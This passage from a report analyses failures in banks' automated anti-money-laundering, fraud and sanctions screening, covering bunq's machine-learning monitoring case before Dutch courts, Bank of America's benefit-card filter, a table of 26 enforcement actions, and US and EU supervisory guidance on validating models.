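| 20% | 1,900 | 800 | 70% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |

If a bank tests a filter during a wave of fraud, the result will overstate how precise the filter will be once the fraud subsides. In the summer of 2020, the share of benefit-card claims that were fraudulent may have been well above 5%, so more than a third of the flags from Bank of America's filter could have been correct. Even if 20% of claims were fraudulent, though, three in ten flags would still be wrong.

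Rejecting a claim when any one of three indicators flags it causes more false alarms than using a single indicator. If each indicator wrongly flagged 4% of honest claims, independently of the others, the three together would wrongly flag about 12% (1 − 0.96³).

### Freezing an account or reviewing it

Whether to freeze a flagged account depends on the chance that it is fraudulent (p), the loss that a freeze would prevent (L) and the harm it would do to an honest customer (H). On average, a freeze prevents more harm than it causes if:

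- p × L > (1 − p) × H

When one flag in three is correct, a freeze is justified only if L is more than twice H. For example, a freeze that would prevent a $1,000 theft must cost an honest customer less than $500. A hold of a few hours while someone checks the account will often meet that test, but a freeze of several months on a person's only income will not, because the customer may lose their home.

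In the example, the bank would have to review 1,425 accounts, which would take one person about 18 weeks at half an hour each. If reviewers judged 90% of both the fraudulent and the honest accounts correctly, they would confirm 428 frauds and leave 95 honest customers' accounts frozen, compared with 950 under an automatic freeze. They would also miss 47 frauds that an automatic freeze would have stopped.

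A bank that pays investigators to review alerts spends money on each false alarm. If it freezes accounts automatically instead, customers bear most of the immediate harm from a wrongful freeze, so the bank has much less reason to reduce false alarms until customers complain or a regulator steps in.

The CFPB prohibited Bank of America from rejecting a benefit cardholder's claim or freezing the account solely because of an automated filter. The bank can still use a filter to decide which claims to examine first. By law, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate a claim, but it can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount. The limit rises to 90 days for some claims, such as those over debit card purchases in shops or payments made within 30 days of the first deposit to the account.

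### What complaints can reveal

A check that wrongly blocks customers is likely to be found out sooner than one that lets launderers through, because customers notice at once when their cards stop working and have a strong reason to complain, while launderers have good reason to keep quiet. Bank of America relied on its filter alone for a little over eight months, while TD Bank left most domestic ACH payments unmonitored for more than a decade. The CFPB does not say what made Bank of America change its approach, so complaints may not have been the only reason.

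Complaints also undercount the harm. From September to December 2020, cardholders waited more than an hour on average to reach the department that accepted claims. Until March 2021, the bank excused Californians from proving their identity through the state only if their complaint of hardship reached its executives through an elected representative, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media.

A bank can measure wrongful freezes without waiting for complaints, because every one of them is on its list of frozen accounts, but it has no such list for missed fraud. It could investigate 400 randomly chosen frozen accounts and estimate the share frozen by mistake to within about five percentage points.

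## bunq and the Dutch central bank: machine-learning checks before a court

Like Monzo, the Dutch app-based bank bunq did not ask its retail customers how they planned to use their accounts. Instead, it used AI to help derive a profile of normal use from customer data, and a Dutch court accepted this alternative in October 2022. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), later fined bunq again, this time over its handling of alerts, some of which came from a machine-learning model.

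### A profile instead of a questionnaire

Dutch anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship before it begins. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains how bunq did this for retail customers:

1. It analysed its customer data and defined a "regular user profile", which it considered to carry a low risk of money laundering.
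2. It assumed that a new customer would fit this profile.
3. It kept checking whether the customer's activity stayed within the profile's limits.
4. If the activity went outside them, it asked the customer questions and changed the profile if necessary.

The limits included an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a maximum balance of €10,000, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. The bank would not contact a 22-year-old who makes 40 payments a month and keeps €800 in the account, but it would ask about the money if €60,000 arrived.

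Once a bank has set limits like these, they work much like fixed rules, and a launderer can evade them in the same way, by staying within them. Suppose a launderer receives 75 payments of €500 in a month and sends each one on before the next arrives. The account handles €37,500 with 150 payments, and its balance never exceeds €500. This activity stays within all three limits, so bunq would need other limits or a separate detection method to notice it. By 2021 bunq had a separate method, machine learning, which its monitoring system combined with business rules.

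### What the central bank objected to

The central bank examined bunq in November 2018. In July 2019 it issued a formal direction ordering bunq to end several breaches of the law. bunq challenged the direction in court, which Allen & Overy notes is unusual for a bank. The case reached the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest administrative court for economic matters.

The central bank argued that bunq had obtained no specific information from its retail customers, so it had only assumed the purpose of their accounts. In the central bank's view, bunq would learn the real purpose from their transactions, after the relationship had begun. The central bank also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual transactions if every retail customer started with the same profile.

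This second argument has some force. A profile of the typical customer shows whether a payment is unusual for customers in general, but not whether it is unusual for the person who received it. A €9,000 balance may be ordinary for an engineer but strange for a student with no income, even though it is within the limit for both.

The tribunal nevertheless found that a reasoned assumption could be enough for bunq to assess a customer's risks. Since bunq had a lawful way to establish the purpose of an account, it could also monitor transactions against that purpose. The tribunal decided the main issues as follows:

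| Issue | Central bank's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of retail accounts | bunq assumed it instead of asking | For bunq: the law does not prescribe a method |
| Purpose of existing business accounts | bunq updated its files from information it already held | For bunq: it did not have to question the customer |
| Transaction monitoring | One profile for all retail customers could not reveal unusual payments | For bunq: no proven breach |
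| Wider rules on banks' integrity controls | bunq had broken them | For bunq: no proven breach |
| Source of funds | bunq had not investigated it properly | Against bunq |
| Owners of business customers | bunq had not properly established who they were | Against bunq |
| Politically exposed persons | bunq had accepted them without the proper permissions | Against bunq |
| External validation and a declaration by management | The direction required both | For bunq: neither was necessary to end the proven breaches |

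The central bank had wanted an outsider to confirm that bunq had carried out the direction, which is different from testing whether a detection model works. The ruling on validation is therefore not authority for leaving a model untested.

### What bunq won

The dispute between bunq and the Dutch central bank (DNB) was mainly about whether a bank had to question each customer, and only indirectly about AI. On the day of the ruling, bunq (2022) told customers that the court had ruled "firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy". Computable, a Dutch trade publication, similarly reported that bunq had largely won and could use machine learning against money laundering. In its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), DNB emphasised the three breaches it had proved.

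All three breaches concerned facts about particular people. A bank cannot learn from statistics on the average customer where one customer's money came from or who owns a company, so no improvement to the user profile would have fixed them.

The law sets an outcome, and the bank may choose how to reach it. A bank that chooses an unusual method needs a reasoned basis for it, which bunq had in its customer data. A supervisor that objects must prove that the bank did not achieve the outcome, not merely that it skipped a customary step. The tribunal added that a supervisor may still hold a bank responsible for wrong judgements that led to a bad result.

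This principle lets banks adopt better methods without waiting for the rules to change. Bird & Bird argues that a customer's transactions usually give a bank more accurate information than the customer's stated plans. That is probably true, and a launderer will lie on a questionnaire. But a customer's statement gives the bank something to compare the transactions with. The file of one bunq business customer, a flower trader, listed expected transactions of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. A few months later the trader was expecting €1.5 million. The bank could see the change because it had recorded the earlier estimate.

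The tribunal accepted bunq's monitoring because it had accepted the profile on which the monitoring relied. It did not establish how much money laundering the system caught, and a method that is lawful in principle can still miss a great deal.

The ruling also weakened two fines that the central bank had imposed on bunq in 2020. The central bank revised them in December 2022, and a Rotterdam court ruled on what remained in August 2023. DutchNews' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023) reports that the judges ordered an 85% cut because bunq's mistakes were far less serious than the central bank had claimed. The court agreed that bunq had broken the law in several customer files. Neither side appealed.

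### The fine of 2025

In 2021 the central bank found that some of the breaches were continuing. bunq completed an action plan in February 2022, and the central bank then examined it again. As a result, the central bank imposed a €2.6 million penalty in May 2025, published that August, for failings between January 2021 and May 2022. Those failings predate the tribunal's ruling.

The central bank reviewed 36 customer files and found inadequate monitoring in 24. It based the fine on four of them, all customers whom bunq itself had classified as high-risk. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision to impose the fine, describes them in detail:

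| Customer | What stood out | What bunq did |
|---|---|---|
| Flower trader | Nearly €4 million in eight months from a Moscow company missing from the trader's list of main business partners | Left no visible assessment of 57 of the 66 payments from that company that had raised alerts |
| A minor | More than 300 incoming payments through payment requests, many of them large for a child, and €8,180 withdrawn in cash | Received no alerts, and looked only at a few payments after a warning from another bank |
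| Dealer in second-hand luxury watches | Turnover up 1,200% within three years | Noted internally that turnover exceeded expectations, but did not ask the customer about it |
| Cryptocurrency trader | A pattern that bunq's own staff considered likely to be money laundering | Left no visible assessment of 194 of 248 alerts |

Even when staff recorded a reason for clearing an alert, it was sometimes plainly wrong. They cleared incoming payments to the flower trader, commenting that the customer used the account for "regular business expenses", such as telephone bills and salaries. They described other incoming payments as not unusually large or rounded, although the central bank saw large round sums from the same company.

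The staff's decisions about what to report were also inconsistent. bunq reported 70 of the cryptocurrency trader's transactions to the Dutch financial intelligence unit, but the central bank could not work out why bunq had chosen those. In one series of similar transactions, staff reported the first ten and cleared the last ten as normal activity.

### The model or the people

The fine was mainly for poor handling of alerts. The central bank (DNB)'s English summary, *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), states that bunq investigated signs of possible crime too superficially or not at all. The alert records show that machine learning produced some of those signs. One reason listed for an alert was "Above machine learning model threshold", and a single payment could trigger both the model and a fixed rule. Improving the model would not have helped with alerts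 that bunq never assessed.

The central bank found that the system had also missed some conspicuous transactions, including those of the minor. The central bank did not say whether a rule, the model or a threshold was at fault, so these misses cannot be attributed to machine learning.

When bunq objected to the fine, it described how effectively its rules and machine learning worked together. DNB (2025) declined to discuss this in its decision on the objection, because the tribunal had confirmed that the design of the system was primarily up to bunq. The central bank had looked only at the result in each file.

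The bunq fine is therefore not a penalty for a defective machine-learning model, and the order against Community Federal cannot be counted as such a penalty either.

Supervising by results takes a lot of work. The central bank needed 74 pages to justify a fine based on four customers, and another 93 to answer bunq's objection. It acknowledged that when a legal standard is open, a supervisor must give particularly thorough reasons for finding a breach.

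bunq disputes the fine. It argues that the central bank expected it to act as an investigative service, and that a central bank official had promised by telephone in September 2023 not to penalise earlier conduct. The central bank denies making that promise. It rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq went to court the following month. bunq had, however, accepted in March 2023 that it might accidentally have missed some risk indicators in the files.

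### How the central bank chose the files

bunq also complained that the files were unrepresentative. The central bank had picked most of the retail customers with a machine-learning method of its own, called an isolation forest, which looks for records that differ from the rest.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each customer from the others. Suppose five customers receive €1,000, €1,100, €1,200, €1,300 and €50,000 a month. A random cut between €1,000 and €50,000 has a 99.4% chance of landing above €1,300, which separates the fifth customer immediately. The customer who receives €1,200 needs at least two cuts, one on each side. In practice, the method repeats this many times with many characteristics, and the customers who need the fewest cuts on average are the outliers.

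Supervisors used their own knowledge to make the final choice from these results. They selected business customers by hand, because flower traders and watch dealers differ too much for the method to compare them usefully. bunq chose four of the 36 files itself.

Both sides have a point. Targeted selection is a sensible way to find breaches. If one high-risk customer in 100 had a seriously deficient file, a random sample of 36 would have only a 30% chance (1 − 0.99^36) of including one. But because the files were not chosen at random, the 24 deficient ones do not show that two-thirds of bunq's high-risk customers were poorly monitored, let alone two-thirds of all its customers.

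The selection may also have made bunq's staff look worse relative to its software. One of the central bank's criteria was a high number of alerts. Customers with many alerts are the most likely to have some that nobody assessed. Customers the system missed would have fewer alerts or none, so a review that starts from alerts will tend to overlook failures in detection.

### Measuring what a learned model misses

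The central bank's review is weak evidence of how well bunq's model performed. Supervisors judged whether a transaction should have prompted questions, without requiring proof of a crime. They gave examples of transactions the system missed but did not estimate how often it missed them. The review therefore cannot show whether the model was better or worse than the rules used alongside it.

A low number of false alarms would not show that the checks work either, as the experiment on Rwandan mobile-money data showed. A bank without synthetic data like the researchers used has to find another way to count the cases its system misses.

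One option is to run the rules and the model side by side on the same customers, with the same number of alerts each, and have investigators assess every alert without knowing which system raised it. In an invented example, each system flags 1,000 customers:

| Result | Reportable customers |
|---|---|
| Found by the rules | 50 |
| Found by the model | 90 |
| Found by both | 30 |
| Found by at least one | 110 |

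If the bank switched off the rules, it would miss 20 suspicious customers whom only the rules had found, even though it could truthfully announce that the model finds 80% more suspicious customers than the rules do.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both systems miss. The model found 30 of the 50 customers whom the rules had found, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all reportable customers, its 90 represent 60% of the total:

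- estimated total = 90 / 0.6 = 150
- missed by both systems = 150 − 110 = 40
- recall of the rules = 50 / 150 ≈ 33%

Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the two systems find suspicious customers independently. In practice, both are likely to flag large round payments and miss small, ordinary-looking ones. Their results then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall of both systems too high. The estimate of 40 is therefore best treated as a minimum. Reviewing a random sample of customers whom neither system flagged would help to check it, though the sample would have to be large if suspicious customers are rare.

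The comparison also depends on a recorded decision for every alert and on investigators who decide similar cases similarly. bunq's files on the flower and cryptocurrency traders met neither condition. The files showed no assessment of 78% of the alerts on the cryptocurrency trader, so the bank could not have calculated a meaningful yield for either the rules or the model on that account, and it had few reliable labels there for training a better model.

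## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Dutch fine on bunq was mainly for alerts that staff had not properly assessed, whereas JPMorgan's surveillance software never received the orders it should have checked. The table lists the 26 main faults at 22 firms, counting subsidiaries with their parents, and omits lesser ones such as Bank of America's out-of-date sanctions watchlists. A fault counts as known if someone at the firm knew of it, or had a clear warning about it, at least six months before the firm fixed it.

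| Firm | System | What failed | How long | Who found it | Known inside? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Monitoring | Alerts capped to suit staffing | At least 5 years | Staff, later the OCC | Yes | $613m |
| ING | Monitoring | Alerts capped to suit staffing | 6 years | Staff, later prosecutors | Yes | €775m |
| Community Federal | Monitoring | Alerts wrongly closed by software | Not stated | OCC | Unclear | None |
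| Merrill Lynch | Reporting | Wrong legal minimum | 10 years | Firm | No | $12m |
| Bank of America and Merrill | Monitoring | Score threshold too high | Over 3½ years | Firm's own sampling | Yes | $7.5m, and part of $1.2bn |
| TD Bank | Monitoring | Most payments not covered | Over 10 years | Staff, later a regulator | Yes | About $3bn |
| UBS | Monitoring | Foreign-currency wires missing | Over 4 years | FinCEN | Yes | $14.5m, then $125m from FinCEN |
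| American Express | Monitoring | Risk assessment neglected cards | About 10 years | Not stated | Unclear | $350m |
| Coinbase Europe | Monitoring | Coding errors in address matching | 1½ years | Sister company and outside validator | No | €21.5m |
| Metro Bank | Monitoring | Mismatched dates | 3 years | Staff | Yes | £16.7m |
| Commonwealth Bank | Cash reports | Missing transaction code | Nearly 3 years | AUSTRAC | No | A$125m of A$700m |
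| Commonwealth Bank | Monitoring | Blank account-type field | 3 years | Firm | Yes | A$100m of A$700m |
| JPMorgan | Surveillance | Orders never reached the system | 7 years | Staff | No | $448m |
| Citigroup | Surveillance | Gaps in coverage not identified | 2½ years | Staff | Yes | £12.6m |
| Canaccord | Surveillance | Poor reports, often unread | About 4 years | FINRA | Yes | $80m |
| Starling | Sanctions | Nearly 99% of the list left out | 5½ years | FCA, later staff | Yes | £29m |
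| Bank of Scotland | Sanctions | Spelling variant, then a reviewer's error | 18 days | Another of its controls | No | £160,000 |
| MidFirst | Sanctions | Customers rescreened only monthly | 2 weeks | Supplier | No | None |
| Apple | Sanctions | Capitals and full stops blocked a match | 2 years | Firm | No | $0.5m |
| Cobham | Sanctions | "Fuzzy" search did not work as named | Not stated | Not stated | No | $0.1m |
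| JPMorgan | Sanctions | Names with hyphens or initials missed | About 6 years | Firm | Yes | None |
| Bittrex | Sanctions | Customers' locations not checked | 20 months | OFAC | No | $24.3m |
| Robinhood | Identity | Automatic approval despite signs of fraud | Nearly 2 years | Not stated | Unclear | Part of $26m |
| Monzo | Identity | No effective address check | About 1½ years | Firm's own decision | Yes | £21.1m |
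| Bank of America | Fraud | Claims rejected on a filter's result alone | 8 months | Firm's own decision | Yes | $225m and redress |
| bunq | Monitoring | Alerts not properly assessed | About 1½ years | Dutch central bank | Unclear | €2.6m |

Firms' own staff, tests or contractors first found 13 of the 26 faults. Authorities found seven, including those at Community Federal, which the OCC found while examining the bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). Luck played a part in several discoveries. JPMorgan's staff found a fault while adding an exchange, Metro's found one while testing an upgrade to a different system, and AUSTRAC was looking for two particular cash reports when it noticed that thousands were missing. None of the published accounts describes police finding the software fault first,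 though subpoenas did alert TD Bank to some of its suspicious customers.

### The suspected patterns and a fifth

Unvalidated thresholds, drift, alert suppression and vendor opacity are the obvious suspects. A fault can belong to more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Faults | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unvalidated threshold or cap | 4 | U.S. Bank, ING, TD Bank, Merrill's legal minimum |
| Drift | 2 | TD Bank, Community Federal |
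| Alert suppression | 5 | U.S. Bank, ING, Community Federal, Bank of America and Merrill, Canaccord |
| Vendor opacity, broadly defined | 4 | Cobham, MidFirst, Bittrex, JPMorgan's name matching |
| Missing data or coding errors | 9 | TD Bank, UBS, JPMorgan's trading data, Metro, Commonwealth Bank (both), Coinbase, Starling, Apple |

The four suspected patterns account for only 11 of the 26 faults. Missing data and coding errors account for another 8 and should count together as a fifth pattern, because in both cases a sensible detection rule fails when real transactions never reach it or the software misreads them. Some of these classifications are debatable, but changing one or two would not make any other pattern more common than the fifth.

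In the best-documented case of a faulty threshold, Bank of America and Merrill had tested the threshold and kept it despite the results, so it does not count as unvalidated. Drift is the rarest pattern, and firms caused more trouble by changing their own systems. Commonwealth Bank introduced a new transaction code and merged account data, and UBS shortened a label.

Only the failure at Cobham clearly fits the definition of vendor opacity. MidFirst and Bittrex could have asked their suppliers what the service covered, and JPMorgan already knew that its name matching was weak. This count of one may be too low, because regulators hold a firm responsible for what it buys and have little need to investigate the supplier's role.

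The remaining seven faults are of three kinds. American Express and Citigroup had not properly worked out what to look for. Monzo had stopped requiring customers to pass a useful check. At Robinhood, bunq, Bank of Scotland and Bank of America's benefit-card business, a system picked up warning signs, but the firm ignored them, misread them or acted on them without investigating.

### Known faults and unknown ones

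Someone inside the firm knew of the fault or had a clear warning in 13 cases, and nobody appears to have known in nine. The other four are unclear. Of the 13, U.S. Bank, ING, Monzo and Bank of America's benefit-card business had adopted the faulty practice as policy. Metro and Starling had warnings but seem not to have understood them. The remaining seven firms or units recognised a fault but were slow to repair it, which is fewer than the nine that appear to have been unaware.

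The known faults also lasted longer, with a median of about four years, compared with just under two for the unknown ones. These figures exclude Cobham, whose fault has no stated length. Knowing about a fault evidently did not ensure a quick repair, but part of the difference may arise because more people have a chance to notice a fault that lasts for years.

The legal standard also makes FinCEN's orders more likely to involve banks whose staff knew of the problem. In its order against Bank of America, FinCEN describes its enforcement role as penalising "willful" violations, which include reckless ones, so its investigators have good reason to look for ignored warnings.

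### Where the faults differ

A design fault is usually visible in the written rules, as Merrill's $25,000 minimum was. A data fault is harder to see because the written rule is correct, and only a check on real records will show that some are missing. Management faults tend to show up in memos, minutes and budgets, as they did at U.S. Bank. One kind of fault can turn into another. TD Bank's failure to monitor domestic ACH payments began as a fault of data and design and became a management fault in 2012, when a senior manager rejected the proposed repair.

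Firms also differed in whether they reported the faults they found. At least three went to the authorities themselves. JPMorgan did so over its trading data, Bank of Scotland over its sanctioned customer, and Merrill, according to a Bank of America statement in ThinkAdvisor's *Merrill, BofA Fined $12M for Suspicious Activity Report Failures* (2023), over its reporting minimum. At TD Bank and U.S. Bank, people who knew of the problem kept it from regulators. The reward for reporting varies a good deal. Britain halved Bank of Scotland's penalty, but JPMorgan still paid $448 million. In 2026, Bank of America got no reduction for its sanctions violations, most of which it had not voluntarily disclosed, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), a summary of the official announcement.

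Of the 26 faults, only Bank of America's benefit-card filter mainly harmed honest customers by blocking them. The others let suspicious activity through or left it uninvestigated. Nobody complains when a bank misses a money launderer. The 2022 review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* says banks generally get little feedback even on the reports they file. The filter was also one of the shorter-lived faults, but one case cannot establish that complaints were the reason.

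The imbalance may also reflect what regulators look for. Anti-money-laundering law punishes missed reports, while wrongful account closures have traditionally attracted less attention. This was changing in 2026, when, according to Gibson Dunn, federal prosecutors subpoenaed banks for the names of customers whose accounts the banks had allegedly closed unfairly and the reasons for the closures.

### Firms that never appear in the record

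Every fault in the table came to an authority's attention, and there is no matching count of similar systems that worked. Without one, the frequency of a pattern among penalised firms does not show how dangerous it is. Suppose regulators penalise 20 banks out of 1,000, and four of the 20 had capped their alerts. The meaning of that figure depends on how many banks cap alerts overall:

- if 100 banks do, 4% of them receive a penalty, compared with 1.8% of the rest (16 / 900)
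- if 300 banks do, 1.3% of them receive a penalty, compared with 2.3% of the rest (16 / 700)

Capping is associated with about twice the risk of a penalty in the first case and a lower-than-average risk in the second, although the enforcement record is the same in both.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that federal agencies cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's compliance programme, the kind that can legally require a formal order. The published cases are therefore among the more serious of a much larger number of violations. GAO's figures do not show how many of those violations involved software.

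GAO also studied the costs of 11 banks that had no recent formal enforcement actions over money laundering. Ten used specialised compliance software, eight of them to look for suspicious activity. These banks cannot serve as a comparison group because GAO did not assess the quality of their programmes, and their monitoring may have had faults that no one had found.

The published cases probably also overstate how long a typical fault lasts, because an examiner who arrives on a random day is ten times as likely to find a five-year fault in progress as a six-month one. But faults that nobody ever finds are missing from the record, and some of those may last the longest.

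Regulators also return to firms they have acted against before. The SEC has acted three times against Merrill over unfiled reports, and FinCEN has acted twice against both TD Bank and UBS. These firms may have been unusually bad at fixing faults, as the UBS findings suggest, but regulators were also checking whether they kept their promises, and a firm with the same fault but no earlier enforcement action might have escaped notice.

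### What the penalties and totals measure

The size of a penalty is a poor guide to the harm. FINRA found that Merrill's wrong minimum led to nearly 1,500 missing reports, so its $12 million in penalties came to about $8,000 a report. Canaccord's $80 million came to up to $500,000 for each of the 160 or more reports it failed to file. A higher figure is reasonable because Canaccord's reports covered thousands of transactions and its staff had falsified records, but that doesn't mean each missing report did 60 times as much damage.

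A firm's history can also increase its penalty. UBS's second FinCEN penalty was more than eight times its first, which Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, takes as a sign that repeat offenders will pay sharply more. That penalty was the largest ever on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, and broke the record Canaccord had set five months earlier. Penalties have also grown generally. GAO put the federal total for anti-money-laundering violations at about $5.2 billion from 2009 through 2015, while TD Bank and Bank of America alone account for more than $4 billion since October 2024. Comparing cases from different years by their fines would therefore be misleading.

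Regulators can count the same failure differently. The SEC (2023) referred to "hundreds" of reports that Merrill failed to file from 2009 to late 2019, while FINRA counted nearly 1,500.

The best-known figure about TD Bank is that 92% of its transactions went unmonitored. Those transactions made up 74% of the total value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. They came to $18.3 trillion, so the total was about $24.7 trillion and the bank monitored about $6.4 trillion. Mistakenly applying the 92% to dollars would put the monitored amount at only $1.6 trillion.

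### What European supervisors found

The European Banking Authority (2025), an EU regulator, studied compliance failures without relying on published penalties. It sent a questionnaire to 58 national authorities, 52 of which replied, and drew on EuReCA, its database of serious weaknesses that supervisors have found. The data cover 2022 to 2024. In 2023 and 2024, supervisors identified 277 material weaknesses related to compliance technology, at more than half of the institutions they had reported on.

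The Authority's press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), describes this as over half of "serious compliance failures", which is a different claim. If supervisors report ten institutions with five weaknesses each, and six of those institutions each have one weakness linked to technology, then technology is involved at 60% of the institutions but in only 12% of the weaknesses.

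In the questionnaire, 55% of authorities rated outsourcing of compliance technology as a significant risk, and 46% rated automation without adequate safeguards as one. About a third were concerned that institutions adopted tools without adequate testing or could not show that the tools worked. Outsourcing ranks much higher here than vendor opacity does among the 26 faults. Possible reasons are that supervisors were rating risks rather than counting failures, and that public orders concentrate on the regulated firm.

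The Authority's findings extend beyond the well-known cases, but they still cover only institutions with weaknesses, because those are the ones EuReCA records. The findings therefore cannot show how often the same products work well elsewhere.

### Management or technology

The European Banking Authority attributes the poor use of compliance technology to a lack of expertise, weak governance and insufficient oversight. It also reviewed a small number of supervisory colleges, the groups of authorities that jointly oversee a firm, in the financial technology sector. The firms often had too few people to handle the alerts their systems raised, and some lacked staff with the skill to analyse them. Fast-growing firms appeared particularly exposed to both problems. On this view, the software itself matters little, and the same managers would have neglected any other control.

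TD Bank is the best evidence that management decisions can cause compliance failures. The bank consistently dealt with compliance problems in the cheapest way, even if that meant ignoring failures, according to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that the bank postponed and cancelled anti-money-laundering projects because it put its flat budget and the "customer experience" first. EagleBank shows that a bank can fail without any software fault. It agreed to pay about $9.7 million after executives overruled compliance staff over a customer's cheque fraud.

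Large banks could probably have afforded to spend more on compliance. GAO estimated that direct compliance costs averaged only about 0.6% of operating expenses at the three largest of the 11 banks it sampled. The sample does not represent the industry, but if costs elsewhere were even roughly similar, large banks that kept their compliance budgets flat did so by choice.

The reply is that technology determines how long a fault stays hidden, and so how much damage it does before any manager has a decision to make. Nine of the faults can be divided, at least roughly, into the time before anyone identified or pointed out the problem and the time after:

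| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's trading data (worst exchange) | 7 years | Months at most |
| Commonwealth Bank's missing code | 33 months | Weeks |
| Metro's date error | 34 months | 3 months |
| Coinbase's last two coding errors | 18 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Commonwealth Bank's blank field | 20 months | 16 months |
| Starling's incomplete list | 44 months | 22 months |
| JPMorgan's name matching | About 3 years | About 3 years |
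| TD Bank's domestic ACH payments | About 4 years | About 12 years |
| Bank of America and Merrill's threshold | Not known | At least 44 months |

Most of the data and coding errors took years to find, then weeks or months to repair. The slowest repairs after discovery were at TD Bank and at Bank of America and Merrill, where a fix would have sent investigators many more alerts. This pattern supports both sides of the argument, since technology explains much of the delay in finding errors, while management and cost explain much of the delay in repairing them. Commonwealth Bank's blank field doesn't fit the pattern well, because it looks like a simple data error but took 16 months to fix.

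Managers also influence the first column, because they decide whether to pay for tests. Metro could have found its missing records years earlier by comparing two counts. But spending does not always help if nobody understands where the system can fail. JPMorgan paid for quarterly checks of its surveillance data but exempted the exchange feeds because it assumed they could not be wrong.

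## Which supervisory tools would have caught these failures

Regulators have several ways to make firms test assumptions, such as JPMorgan's belief that its exchange feeds were reliable, but testing helps mainly with faults that nobody at the firm knows about. In half of the 26 cases, somebody at the firm already knew about the fault or had a clear warning of it. Those firms needed a way to make managers act, or to alert the regulator when they didn't.

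### Independent validation

For 15 years the main US standard for validation was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers examine it, and to review every model at least once a year. In 2021 regulators added a statement on anti-money-laundering systems. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* quotes the practice they had in mind, which was to test periodically whether thresholds still work and to have someone independent validate the system's method and effectiveness.

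Validation can find errors inside a detection system. An outside validator found two of Coinbase's three coding errors, and a competent one would probably have noticed that Starling was screening against only 39 names. But a validator who used only data already in the system would have missed the orders missing from JPMorgan's system and the records rejected at Metro. At Bank of America, below-threshold testing had already revealed the problem.

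On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced both documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the rescissions, and the new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Banks should still examine a model's design, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it, but the guidance no longer sets a yearly interval. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but under a footnote they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026) calls the change a shift towards flexibility.

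The definition of a model is also narrower and now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, so TD Bank's wire scenarios and Merrill's $25,000 floor would probably fall outside it. The guidance therefore fits learned models better than the fixed rules involved in most of the enforcement actions. Community Federal is also far below the size the regulators had in mind.

The rescission may matter less in practice than it seems to. Mondaq pointed out that the 2021 statement might lack the force of law, but that the law itself requires monitoring systems to be reasonably designed. A regulator could still easily decide that an untested system fails that requirement. Regulators can also order validation at individual banks, as the OCC did with Bank of America in 2024.

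### How US regulators treat AI

The 2026 guidance applies to ordinary machine learning, such as a model that scores payments. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are new and changing fast. The regulators said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its own examiners that covers part of this gap. Following an executive order, OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the law already defined as artificial intelligence. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that standard, Bank of America's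 benefit-card filter, which used three crude indicators, needed far more control than a complex model that only ranks alerts for investigators.

The framework also suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. That would suit systems like UBS's, whose monthly statistics looked normal while wires went missing. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks.

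State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Whether validation makes banks slow

Banks object that criminals change their methods faster than a bank can validate a new threshold. The American Bankers Association (2021), a trade group, told regulators that the risks in this field vary so much that many banks found the model guidance hard to apply. It asked for examples, not different principles, to show when a rule becomes a model, when an adjustment is big enough to matter, and how often validation is needed.

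Regulators have responded mostly by allowing more flexibility. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it tells users about the limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use. The FCA's suggestion of frequent light checks is similarly flexible. FinCEN went further in April 2026, saying it shared the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes at all.

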